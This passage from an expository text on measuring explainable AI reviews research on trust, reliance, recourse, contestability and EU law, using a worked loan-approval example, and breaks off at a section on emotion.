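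The assumption is plausible. People tend to use automated systems they trust and reject those they distrust, so anyone who wants people to use AI has a reason to care about trust. Explanations also seem to give people grounds for trust. If an officer sees that the model refused an applicant because of heavy debts, and would have refused for the same reason, the model looks sensible. In 2016, the developers of LIME described explanations as important for "getting humans to trust" machine learning. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) notes that the LIME paper also shows an explanation exposing a bad reason for a prediction, so the developers knew that explanations could give people grounds for not trusting a model. DARPA's wording, "appropriately trust", allows for this too.

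In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) use the term "explainability-trust hypothesis" for the common assumption that explainability "is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They quote twelve papers that connect explanations with trust in this way and five that refer more cautiously to appropriate trust. They also cite experiments that go against the hypothesis. In one by Kizilcec, too much information eroded trust, and in another by Papenmeier and colleagues, explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it.

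Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. An officer who already trusts the model completely can't trust it more. An explanation may reveal a fault, such as the model treating the staff of merged firms as new employees. The officer may also be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the model. In the second case the explanation has succeeded, but a study that counted only increases in trust would record it as a failure. Kästner and colleagues accept that some explanations raise trust in some conditions, and object only to assuming that explanations do so in general.

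### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, separates trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, trust is an attitude, and reliance is what people do with the system's advice. In a much-cited definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

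Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. Kästner and colleagues imagine a judge who trusts a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly person who doesn't trust a navigation system despite knowing that it is very reliable. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the risk involved, and may depend on emotions such as anger.

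Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in AI requires risk. A loan officer who relies on a credit score takes a risk because the applicant might default, but this counts as trust only if the officer sees default as both possible and undesirable. By this standard, a study may not measure trust if its online participants judge invented applications and lose nothing by being wrong.

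Jacovi and colleagues also ask what people are trusting a model to do, which they call the contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. An officer could trust the loan model to predict repayment but not to treat men and women equally. Trust in a model's correctness can also depend on the case. Suppose a model is right about only half of all applications, but an explanation reveals that it is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about self-employed ones. The officer now knows when to believe the model, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

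Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One loan officer might trust a loan model after comparing a year of its predictions with actual repayments, and another because the software looks professional. If the model works well, both are right to expect good predictions, but only the first officer's trust is warranted, because the second would trust a bad model just as much. Jacovi and colleagues say warranted trust can come from evidence that the model reasons well, which an explanation can provide, or from evidence that it behaves well, which a record of past performance can provide.

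A researcher can test for unwarranted trust by giving some participants a deliberately worse model with the same style of explanation. If they trust it as much as other participants trust the better model, their trust does not depend on the model's quality.

Kästner and colleagues instead define a system as trustworthy to a particular person if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing so. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Explanations can increase trustworthiness in this sense by supplying the justification, but not in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because explaining a model doesn't change what it can do.

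### Trust questionnaires

Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it by asking people. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give the example of Jian and colleagues' 12-item scale, in which researchers combine a person's answers into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues think questionnaires are better suited to measuring trust than behavioural measures are, but warn against using the answers to infer what people will do.

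Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, doubt that the scores mean much. Jian and colleagues developed their scale for automation, where people often supervise a machine doing a repetitive task, which can be quite different from working with an AI adviser. Nobody can say how much trust a 5 out of 7 represents, or whether the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 4 to 5. The same score could also describe trust in a self-driving car whether a mistake would cause a delay or kill a passenger. Most studies measure trust in a single session, although it changes as people gain experience.

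A study that randomly assigns people to groups can show that an explanation raised the scores, even if it's unclear what a 5 means. Benk and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they say that researchers can't interpret a difference between groups without understanding what the values represent. But the bank would still not know whether a rise of half a point was large enough to matter, or whether it was a good thing.

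A single score may also combine two attitudes, trust and distrust. Visser and colleagues describe research that treats distrust as a separate dimension, so that a person can have high levels of both at once. An officer might strongly agree both that the model is usually right and that it needs watching. If the researcher reverses the score for the second statement and averages the two, this officer gets the same middling score as one who has no opinion. Yet the first officer's attitude may be ideal for working with an imperfect model. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that the case for two dimensions still rests more on common sense than on evidence.

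*Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests why a low score might be useful. Participants checked factual claims with an AI system that gave a verdict, an explanation and the evidence. Those who trusted the system more used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are small and don't show which came first, but an explanation that raised trust in this setting might also discourage people from checking.

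Researchers could also ask whether people trust the explanation itself. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies, of which 15 measured how trustworthy people found the model. Of the 17 studies that included explanations, only 3 asked the same about the explanation. Most of these studies would therefore not detect a person who likes the model but thinks its explanations are invented.

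### Agreement and switching

Other researchers watch what people do. The simplest measure, the agreement fraction, is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

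If an officer plans to lend £10,000 but settles on £14,000 after the model suggests £20,000, the weight of advice is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. An officer who ignored the model would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1.

Papers sometimes report measures of reliance as "trust". Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that measured trust differently. Lai and Tan, who asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues, who explained university admissions decisions, used a questionnaire and found that explanations had no effect on trust. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Lai and Tan's measure was of reliance rather than trust.

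Agreement and switching also count following bad advice as a success, which is a more serious flaw. Suppose loan officers see a model's recommendation to approve or refuse each loan, and a researcher examines 100 decisions made without explanations and 100 made with them. In each set, the model is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
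| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement with the model | 72 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 40% | 70% |

Agreement rises by 14 decisions, but officers make only two more correct decisions, because they gain eight by following good advice and lose six by following bad advice. Over-reliance, shown in the last row, rises from 40% to 70%. Under-reliance, the share of right advice that officers reject, falls from 20% to 10%.

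Whether the explanations helped depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose officers responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, but the model were right only 60 times in 100. Without explanations they would make 48 + 24 = 72 correct decisions, and with explanations 54 + 12 = 66. The explanations slightly improved decisions with the better model, but they would worsen decisions with this one. The costs of mistakes matter too. The bank could lose money even with the better model if the six extra errors are loans that nobody repays and the eight extra correct decisions are small loans to reliable customers.

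### The two ratios of appropriate reliance

Counting right and wrong advice separately is an improvement, but it doesn't show what the officers would have decided alone. An officer who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide both before and after seeing the advice.

With two possible answers, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

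Relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (wrong first decisions that received right advice)

Relative self-reliance = (right first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (right first decisions that received wrong advice)

The table adds first decisions to the loan example, with the same totals as before.

| First decision | Recommendation | Cases | Switched without explanations | Switched with explanations |
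|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 4/20 (20%) to 12/20 (60%), while relative self-reliance falls from 12/14 (86%) to 6/14 (43%). The officers are now more likely to accept correct advice when their first decision was wrong, but less likely to keep a correct decision when the advice is wrong.

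The first decisions also show how much harm the advice did. Without explanations, officers followed 8 wrong recommendations, but they had already made the same mistake in 6 of these cases, so the advice misled them only twice. With explanations, it misled them 8 times. The total number of wrong recommendations followed, which rose from 8 to 14, understated the proportional increase.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the simpler approach of counting how often people followed right and wrong advice, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a third approach, which considers whether the AI's influence helps or harms the person and also classifies the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. For example, if an officer and a model make the same mistake, this approach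 classifies it as detrimental reliance.

Asking for a first decision can itself change reliance, because someone who has already committed to an answer may think harder about the case or be reluctant to back down. The ratios may therefore not describe reliance at work, where an officer might see the model's recommendation on opening the file. They also use only part of the data. In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from 14 cases in 100, so a single changed decision moves it by seven percentage points.

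The ratios also don't settle what "appropriate" should mean. Schemmer and colleagues describe an older definition, from Wang and colleagues, based on how reliance affects performance. Under that definition, it is appropriate for a person who is right 50% of the time to always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues accept this when the machine's errors are random, because nobody could identify them. When the errors form a pattern, they want people to judge case by case. The bank's officers could get 80 decisions right by following the model every time, more than they get right with its explanations. But they would then never catch its mistake about merged firms, which an attentive person could learn to recognise.

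### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Atf and Lewis searched for papers published between 2017 and 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and kept 90 of 1,305. Their random-effects model, which allows the true result to differ between studies, gives a correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

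The correlation of about 0.2 that Atf and Lewis report between explainability and trust is weak by their own scale, which counts 0.1 to 0.3 as weak, although their abstract calls it moderate. Squared, it implies that differences in explainability would account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis also describe a study by Cech and Wagner of an app in Vienna that calculated people's carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to the participants, who trusted the app largely because researchers had built it rather than a company.

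The confidence interval is narrow because there were so many studies, but it applies only to the average correlation. Results varied a good deal between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3, which means that about 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their tau-squared of 0.009 means that true correlations vary with a standard deviation of about 0.095, so a new study could plausibly have a true correlation anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.38. The bank can learn little about its own explanations from the average, because the 90 studies covered many kinds of model, explanation and display.

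How the studies measured trust adds to the uncertainty. Sixty used surveys and questionnaires, which have the problems already described. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is hard to see how these produced correlations that could be combined with the rest.

A correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. In studies that asked participants how explainable a system seemed, people who already trusted it may have rated its explanations more highly. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, but they would not show whether the systems deserved the trust. Explanations that made people trust a bad model would raise the correlation as much as explanations that made them trust a good one. Since trust and reliance can differ, the correlation of 0.196 doesn't measure whether people made better decisions.

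### Placebic explanations

An explanation might raise trust even if it gives no information. Psychologists call such explanations "placebic". In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people queuing for a photocopier to let someone go first. For small requests, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though it applied to everyone in the queue.

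Eiband and colleagues brought the idea to AI in 2019 by comparing real and placebic explanations in a study of 30 people. Sperrle and colleagues report that trust differed little between the two, and they call this result worrying. At the bank, a placebic explanation might be "The model refused this application after analysing the applicant's data."

The sample of 30 people was too small to show that real and empty explanations have the same effect, since it could easily miss a moderate difference. Sperrle and colleagues also note that many of the trust experiments in their review involved recommendations or social media feeds, where mistakes have minor consequences. People may read explanations more carefully when money or health is at stake. In the photocopier experiment, giving an empty reason no longer increased compliance when the request was large.

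Still, the result is a good reason to add a third group to the loan trial, whose officers receive empty explanations. If they trust the model as much as officers who receive real explanations, the content of the real explanations isn't what raises trust. A trial that compared only real explanations with no explanations could not show this.

### Whether explanations improve joint decisions

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, they could do better together than either does alone. Researchers call this complementary team performance. In the loan example, the officers' first decisions were right 74 times and the model was right 80 times, so the team would need more than 80 correct decisions. The officers got 78 right with explanations, which was better than their first decisions but worse than the model.

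Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help teams of people and AI outperform either working alone. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review is positive, because a far better AI leaves little for a person to add. The teams did outperform both, but explanations did not increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Xu and colleagues later found much the same among lay people in the dermatology experiment.

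Schemmer and colleagues list five studies of how explanations affect appropriate reliance and class the effects as mixed. They class explanations that show people which inputs mattered as harmful in the studies by Bansal and by Buçinca, but helpful in those by Wang and Yin and by Yang. They also class explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence, which Bansal and colleagues tested, as helpful.

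Newer reviews group the experiments by result rather than combining the effects into one estimate. In Raees and Papangelis's review, explanations that used examples or input weights had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. Second opinions improved appropriate reliance, as did cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide first. This supports comparing explanations with a second officer's opinion in the loan trial. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise and 7 only simulated the AI, so trained loan officers might respond differently.

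*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments and also found mixed effects. It reports, for example, that counterfactual explanations have reduced over-reliance among both experts and lay people. This may be because a counterfactual shows people what the output depends on, which helps them notice when it depends on something it shouldn't.

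The content and setting of an explanation probably account for some of the disagreement. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not do so significantly. For our applicant, the range version might be that any debt ratio up to 0.38 would have led to approval, and the single-value version only that a ratio of 0.38 would have. Even ranges no longer increased reliance when the researchers hid important information about the case. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. People can check evidence in the question for themselves, but an officer has no easy way to check an input weight.

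*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations from language models increased reliance, while expressions of uncertainty reduced it. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources only weakly support the answer. People may assume a citation supports the answer without opening it.

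### Whether trust is the right target

Kästner and colleagues think designers should put trustworthiness before trust. Designers can do a lot to make a system work properly, but trust also depends on advertising, past experience and friends' opinions. Distrust of a trustworthy system usually does less harm than trust in an untrustworthy one. People may also come to trust a trustworthy system over time, while trust in an untrustworthy one is likely to collapse when the system fails.

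Benk and colleagues propose that researchers stop measuring trust directly and instead study things that make it possible, such as whether an explanation is useful and whether people can criticise the AI's output. A designer can tell what to fix from a finding that officers can't tell which input is wrong, but not from an average trust score of 4.8.

Making trust the goal is also risky. Atf and Lewis use the term "trust enforcement" for trying to instil trust by showing people selected information, and "trust empowerment" for giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. A bank that rewarded its designers for higher trust scores would encourage trust enforcement, because selecting favourable information is easier than improving the model.

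The best argument for keeping trust as a goal is that people can't check everything. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue that explainability fosters trust. On their account, trusting a system involves monitoring it less, and explanations can help justify the belief that the system is trustworthy. A bank officer who re-examined every application in full would gain nothing from the model, so the bank needs officers to know when they can safely stop checking. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that explanation has limits even when the explainer has complete knowledge and communicates perfectly. If so, people will always have to accept some outputs they don't fully understand.

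This argument supports calibrated trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is, but not higher trust in general. Calibration is harder to measure because it requires comparable scales for trust and trustworthiness. Benk and colleagues think researchers know how to do this only for simple contracts such as accuracy. Still, the bank could ask officers how many of the next 100 recommendations they expect to be right. For the model in the example, an answer of 95 would be 15 too high. A better test would ask separately about salaried applicants, self-employed applicants and the staff of merged firms, because an officer could get the overall figure right and still trust the model in the wrong cases.

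For the loan officers, reliance should be the main outcome, because what they do affects the bank and its applicants. The researcher can record officers' decisions before they see the model's advice, report results separately for right and wrong advice, and compare the accuracy of the officers alone, the model alone and the two together. A trust questionnaire could help show whether officers would keep using the model after the trial, though only a longer study could confirm it. Refused applicants receive a decision rather than advice, so measures of agreement and switching make little sense for them. The researcher could instead ask whether applicants trust the bank's stated reasons, and compare answers from applicants given accurate reasons with answers from a group who consented to take part in an invented case and were given false reasons.

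## Measuring control

Our refused applicant may understand the decision and believe the bank's reasons but still be unable to do anything about it. Researchers often justify explanations by saying that explanations give people control, but they use "control" to mean at least four different things.

| What "control" means | Example at the bank | Usual measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
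| Developers find and fix faults | A data scientist notices that the model treats the staff of merged firms as new employees | Faults found | Researchers can count only the faults they know about |
| Users correct the system's behaviour | A loan officer tells the model to give less weight to years in job | Improvement in the model after corrections | The gain may come from the correction tool, not the explanation |
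| Affected people change or contest a decision | The applicant pays off a debt and reapplies, or appeals | Cost and success of the advised change | The model may change before the person reapplies |
| People feel in control | The applicant believes they can influence the outcome | Questionnaire ratings | The belief may be false |

### Developers finding and fixing faults

To measure whether explanations help developers find faults, a researcher has to know which faults a model has, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. For example, the researcher could build ten faults into a copy of the loan model and give 40 data scientists two hours each to look for them, 20 with explanations and 20 without. If those with explanations found six faults on average and the others found four, the explanations would have helped.

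The researcher should also count false alarms, because an odd-looking attribution can lead a developer to look for a fault that doesn't exist. Since the claim covers repairing faults as well as finding them, the researcher also needs to rerun the repaired model on the affected applications and check that the repair hasn't caused mistakes elsewhere.

Planted faults can make explanations look better than they are. A researcher testing feature attributions may plant faults that attributions reveal, such as too much weight on one input. Attributions would be less likely to reveal that the training data contained almost no self-employed applicants.

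### Users correcting a system

Some systems let users correct the explanation and then change the model to match. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into hockey and baseball. EluciDebug shows the words behind each prediction, with bars for how strongly each word points to either sport. Users can add words, delete them or drag the bars. If someone raises a word's hockey bar, the program calculates as if it had seen that word more often in hockey messages.

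The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages as hockey or baseball. Both versions started with ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

Kulesza and colleagues scored the resulting models with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The models corrected through explanations averaged 0.85, compared with 0.77 for those trained by labelling alone. Participants with explanations had labelled 47 messages on average, while the others had labelled 182. Each correction by the group with explanations improved the score about twice as much, and that group did 52% better on a test of how the program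 made its predictions.

These F1 scores come from models that used a limited set of words, initially the ten most informative. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. It had labelled almost four times as many messages, and the larger vocabulary let the model learn more from them. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce. A bank with records of thousands of past loans might improve its model more by adding data than by correcting explanations.

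The experiment also can't show that the explanations caused the improvement, because the participants who saw them were also the only ones who could edit the words. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback independently in two online experiments with 180 people each, using the same task of sorting hockey and baseball emails. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had already sorted. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the model's answers, and a third could suggest three useful words per email.

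The model in the first experiment had an accuracy of about 76.5%. After the experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback to it. The suggested words raised accuracy to 86.2% on average, and the corrected answers raised it to 83.6%. Showing participants explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This suggests that EluciDebug's users may have benefited mainly from being able to edit words. But EluciDebug gave a fuller explanation, which included all the words the model used, and immediately showed users the effect of each correction. Smith-Renner and colleagues highlighted three words and didn't update the model while people were using it. Explanations may help more when people can try a correction, see what happens and try again.

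### Advice on how to change a decision

Applicants refused by a bank usually can't edit its model, but they may be able to change their own circumstances. A counterfactual explanation can serve as advice on what to change, which researchers call recourse.

Take a version of the bank's model that approves people like our applicant if their debt ratio is 0.40 or lower. The applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 a month towards debts, so their ratio is 1,350/3,000 = 0.45. The bank advises them to lower it to 0.40:

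0.40 × 3,000 = 1,200

1,350 − 1,200 = 150

The applicant therefore has to pay 150 less each month. They could also reach 0.40 by earning another 375 a month, which would bring their income to 1,350/0.40 = 3,375. Both routes lower the ratio by 0.05, so the researcher should measure how much money or time each takes, or how difficult it is. For example, clearing a car loan early with 12 payments of 150 left would cost about 1,800.

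The applicant saves for eight months, clears the car loan and reapplies with a ratio of 0.40. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained the model on newer data, and the limit has fallen to 0.35. Approval now requires debt payments of no more than 0.35 × 3,000 = 1,050 a month. The applicant still pays 1,200, so the bank refuses them again. They would have had to cut their payments by 300, twice as much as the bank advised.

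The advice would have passed the tests in the earlier sections. It was true of the model that made the first decision, and the applicant understood it well enough to follow it exactly. It failed because the applicant had no control over the limit, which the bank could change. A researcher who checked the advice only against the original model would have recorded a success, so the test has to use whichever model is running when people reapply.

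The success rate also depends on whom the researcher counts. Suppose 100 refused applicants receive advice, 40 follow it, and 28 of those 40 get a loan. The success rate is 70% among those who followed the advice but 28% among all who received it. If 15 of another 100 refused applicants later got a loan without any advice, the advice accounts for about 13 extra loans. The 70% figure is misleading by itself because people who can afford to pay off debts might have got a loan anyway.

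The bank could protect applicants by honouring its advice for a year, even if the model changes, but it would then sometimes lend to people the new model classifies as bad risks. Alternatively, it could build in a safety margin by recommending a ratio of 0.33. This would have worked for our applicant, but it means cutting payments by 360 a month instead of 150, and many applicants would make the larger cut unnecessarily. Honouring the advice seems fairer because it puts the risk of retraining on the bank, which decides when to retrain.

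Advice can also get an applicant approved without making them more likely to repay. If the applicant cleared the car loan with money borrowed from a relative, the recorded ratio would fall but the real debt would not. The applicant would have gained control over the decision, but the bank's prediction would be less accurate.

### What counts as an action

Researchers call an explanation actionable if people can do something with it. Some reserve the word for explanations that let people change an outcome, but Mansi, Kim and Riedl use it more broadly in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026). They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about two imaginary AI systems, one that recommended drug doses and another that placed students in courses. The participants looked at a mock interface and described what they would do and what information they would need.

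Mansi and colleagues identified 60 types of action and 12 categories of information. They counted 200 instances of people doing something in the system, such as requesting more information, and 270 of people doing something outside it, such as calling a pharmacist. The other 2,190 instances, about 82%, were what they call mental state actions, such as comparing options, setting expectations or trusting the system more, though one doctor who mentioned trust conceded that it was "not an active verb".

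Including mental actions makes sense for a doctor, whose job is partly to weigh evidence before acting. But it also makes actionability much easier to achieve. A letter that persuaded our applicant to accept a mistaken refusal would have produced a mental action without giving the applicant any more control. A study that reports actionability should therefore give separate results for changes of mind, attempts to change something and attempts that worked.

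The counts show what people said they would do with an interface that didn't respond to them, so they don't measure how often anyone would act at work. The interviews are more useful for learning what would make action possible. Participants wanted to know how to report a problem and what would happen afterwards. Timing also matters, because a correction that arrives after the decision has taken effect may be no use to the person who asked for it. One teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system, because they needed the recommendation immediately. A doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes.

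### Contesting a decision

Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, whereas explainability only helps them understand it. For example, an applicant who contests a bank's refusal argues that the bank should change the decision, instead of accepting it and trying to meet the model's requirements by following the bank's advice.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts in AI regulation and design how explaining decisions relates to contesting them. The experts sorted 40 cards naming ways to do either, then discussed a French system that flags people for possible welfare fraud. They tended to put explanations in a single group but divided contestation among several, including appeals, corrections, audits and legal remedies. They saw both as ways to empower citizens, and one pointed out that people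 can't contest a system without knowing what it is for and how it works.

Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which tell people how a system reached a decision, from normative ones, which justify the decision or the system. Our applicant needs a descriptive explanation to discover that the bank has recorded their 12 years in the job as zero. To argue that the bank shouldn't penalise short employment at all, they need a normative explanation of why it does. They could make that argument alone or with other applicants, in court or through a complaints office.

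The experts described three situations in which explanation and contestation would not help people: when a system exists to punish the people it judges, when it disproportionately targets vulnerable groups, and when ways to complain outside the courts are hidden or missing. In the first two, a person might win an appeal while the policy stayed the same. Some experts thought collective action had a better chance of changing the system. They also worried that an institution with a good appeals process could be overwhelmed by requests. The participants were specialists imagining the position of welfare claimants, so their answers don't show how claimants experience contestation.

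To measure contestability at the bank, a researcher could track what happens after a set of mistaken refusals. Suppose the bank refused 20 applicants because of false records. Twelve notice the mistake, eight of them complain, and the bank reverses six of the decisions. It has upheld 75% of the complaints but corrected only 30% of the mistakes. Better explanations might help the eight people who noticed nothing. The four who noticed but didn't complain may need a simpler form or more time, and the two whose complaints failed may need a reviewer with the authority to overrule the model. The researcher should also check how often the bank reverses correct refusals, since it could uphold 100% of valid complaints by granting every appeal.

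### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a company justifies such a decision by a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention explanations, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Vilone and Longo (2020), states that it introduced a right to one. Schmude and colleagues describe the existence of such a right as debated. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

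The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified Article 15 in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

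The bank's letter about the 0.40 limit might largely meet this standard. But the ruling concerns how the company reached its decision and doesn't guarantee that the same change will lead to approval later.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its supplier. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so a bank couldn't avoid the duty by having an officer sign each refusal.

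Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the July 2026 amendment didn't change the dates of obligations it didn't address. But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For credit assessment, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably do little for loan applicants before then.

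Article 86 may not help our applicant even after December 2027. Under the amendment published on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to private companies' high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its model before that date might therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 until it redesigned the model. A regulator or court may have to decide whether routine retraining, which was enough to defeat the applicant's efforts, counts as a significant design change.

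### Control and the feeling of control

Explanations may give people only the feeling of control. A bank could send every refused applicant a clear letter and an appeal form, never change a decision, and still get good ratings on a questionnaire. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful control requires both understanding how a system makes decisions and being able to intervene effectively. For example, a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis must be able to change it, and the change must take effect.

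The experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues partly support the objection. With the less accurate model, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more than people who couldn't, even though the model never changed while they were using it. But they had been told that the model would take their feedback into account later, and their feedback was good enough to have improved it. The questionnaire also measured frustration and trust, not whether people felt in control. In another experiment, though, people who gave feedback to a simulated object detection system came to trust it less.

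With the less accurate model, by contrast, the explanations themselves made people more frustrated and less trusting, apparently because they exposed how poor the model was. Of the people who saw explanations, 81% gave reasons suggesting that the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. The experience was especially bad for people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback. A company that wanted only to make people feel in control might therefore do better to offer a feedback button and no explanation.

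Many people also expected the model to improve when they had no reason to. Among those who couldn't give feedback, 53% predicted that the less accurate model would now be right about an email it had previously got wrong. This was less common among people who had seen explanations (43%) than among those who hadn't (63%), so the explanations don't seem to have caused the misconception.

A researcher could test the objection with volunteers who play applicants in invented cases. Everyone would receive the same explanation and appeal form, but a reviewer would read only half of the appeals, and the researcher would reveal this afterwards. If both groups rated their control at about 5 out of 7 before they learned the results, but the bank corrected 12 of 20 mistakes in the group whose appeals were read and none in the other, the ratings would have measured only a feeling of control.

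An explanation can't give people control unless someone or something responds to what they do with it. The applicant who cleared the car loan had an accurate explanation but no power over the limit. But an appeals process can be useless without an explanation, because people can't appeal against a mistake they don't know about.

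## Measuring emotion

Emotion can be a state a person is already in when they receive an explanation, a reaction the explanation causes, or something the explanation expresses or takes into account. For example, our refused applicant may already be anxious about money when the bank's letter arrives, the letter may make them angry, and it may contain an apology.

Definitions of explainability rarely mention emotion. Those by Bohlender and Köhl, Chazette and colleagues, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues refer to understanding and to the people who need it, but not to how those people feel. The words common to the definitions Zhang and colleagues collected concern systems, decisions and understanding. In *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, Schütze, Richter and Wrede (2025) observe that the field has traditionally assumed a rational user. The broader definitions could include emotion under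 "context", but researchers are unlikely to measure it unless they name it explicitly.

The design of an experiment depends on which role of emotion it tests. To test how existing feelings affect people's response to an explanation, researchers have to change people's mood before they receive it. To test what feelings an explanation causes, researchers have to record people's reactions during it. To test emotional content, they change the wording but keep the facts the same.

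### Questionnaires, heartbeats and faces

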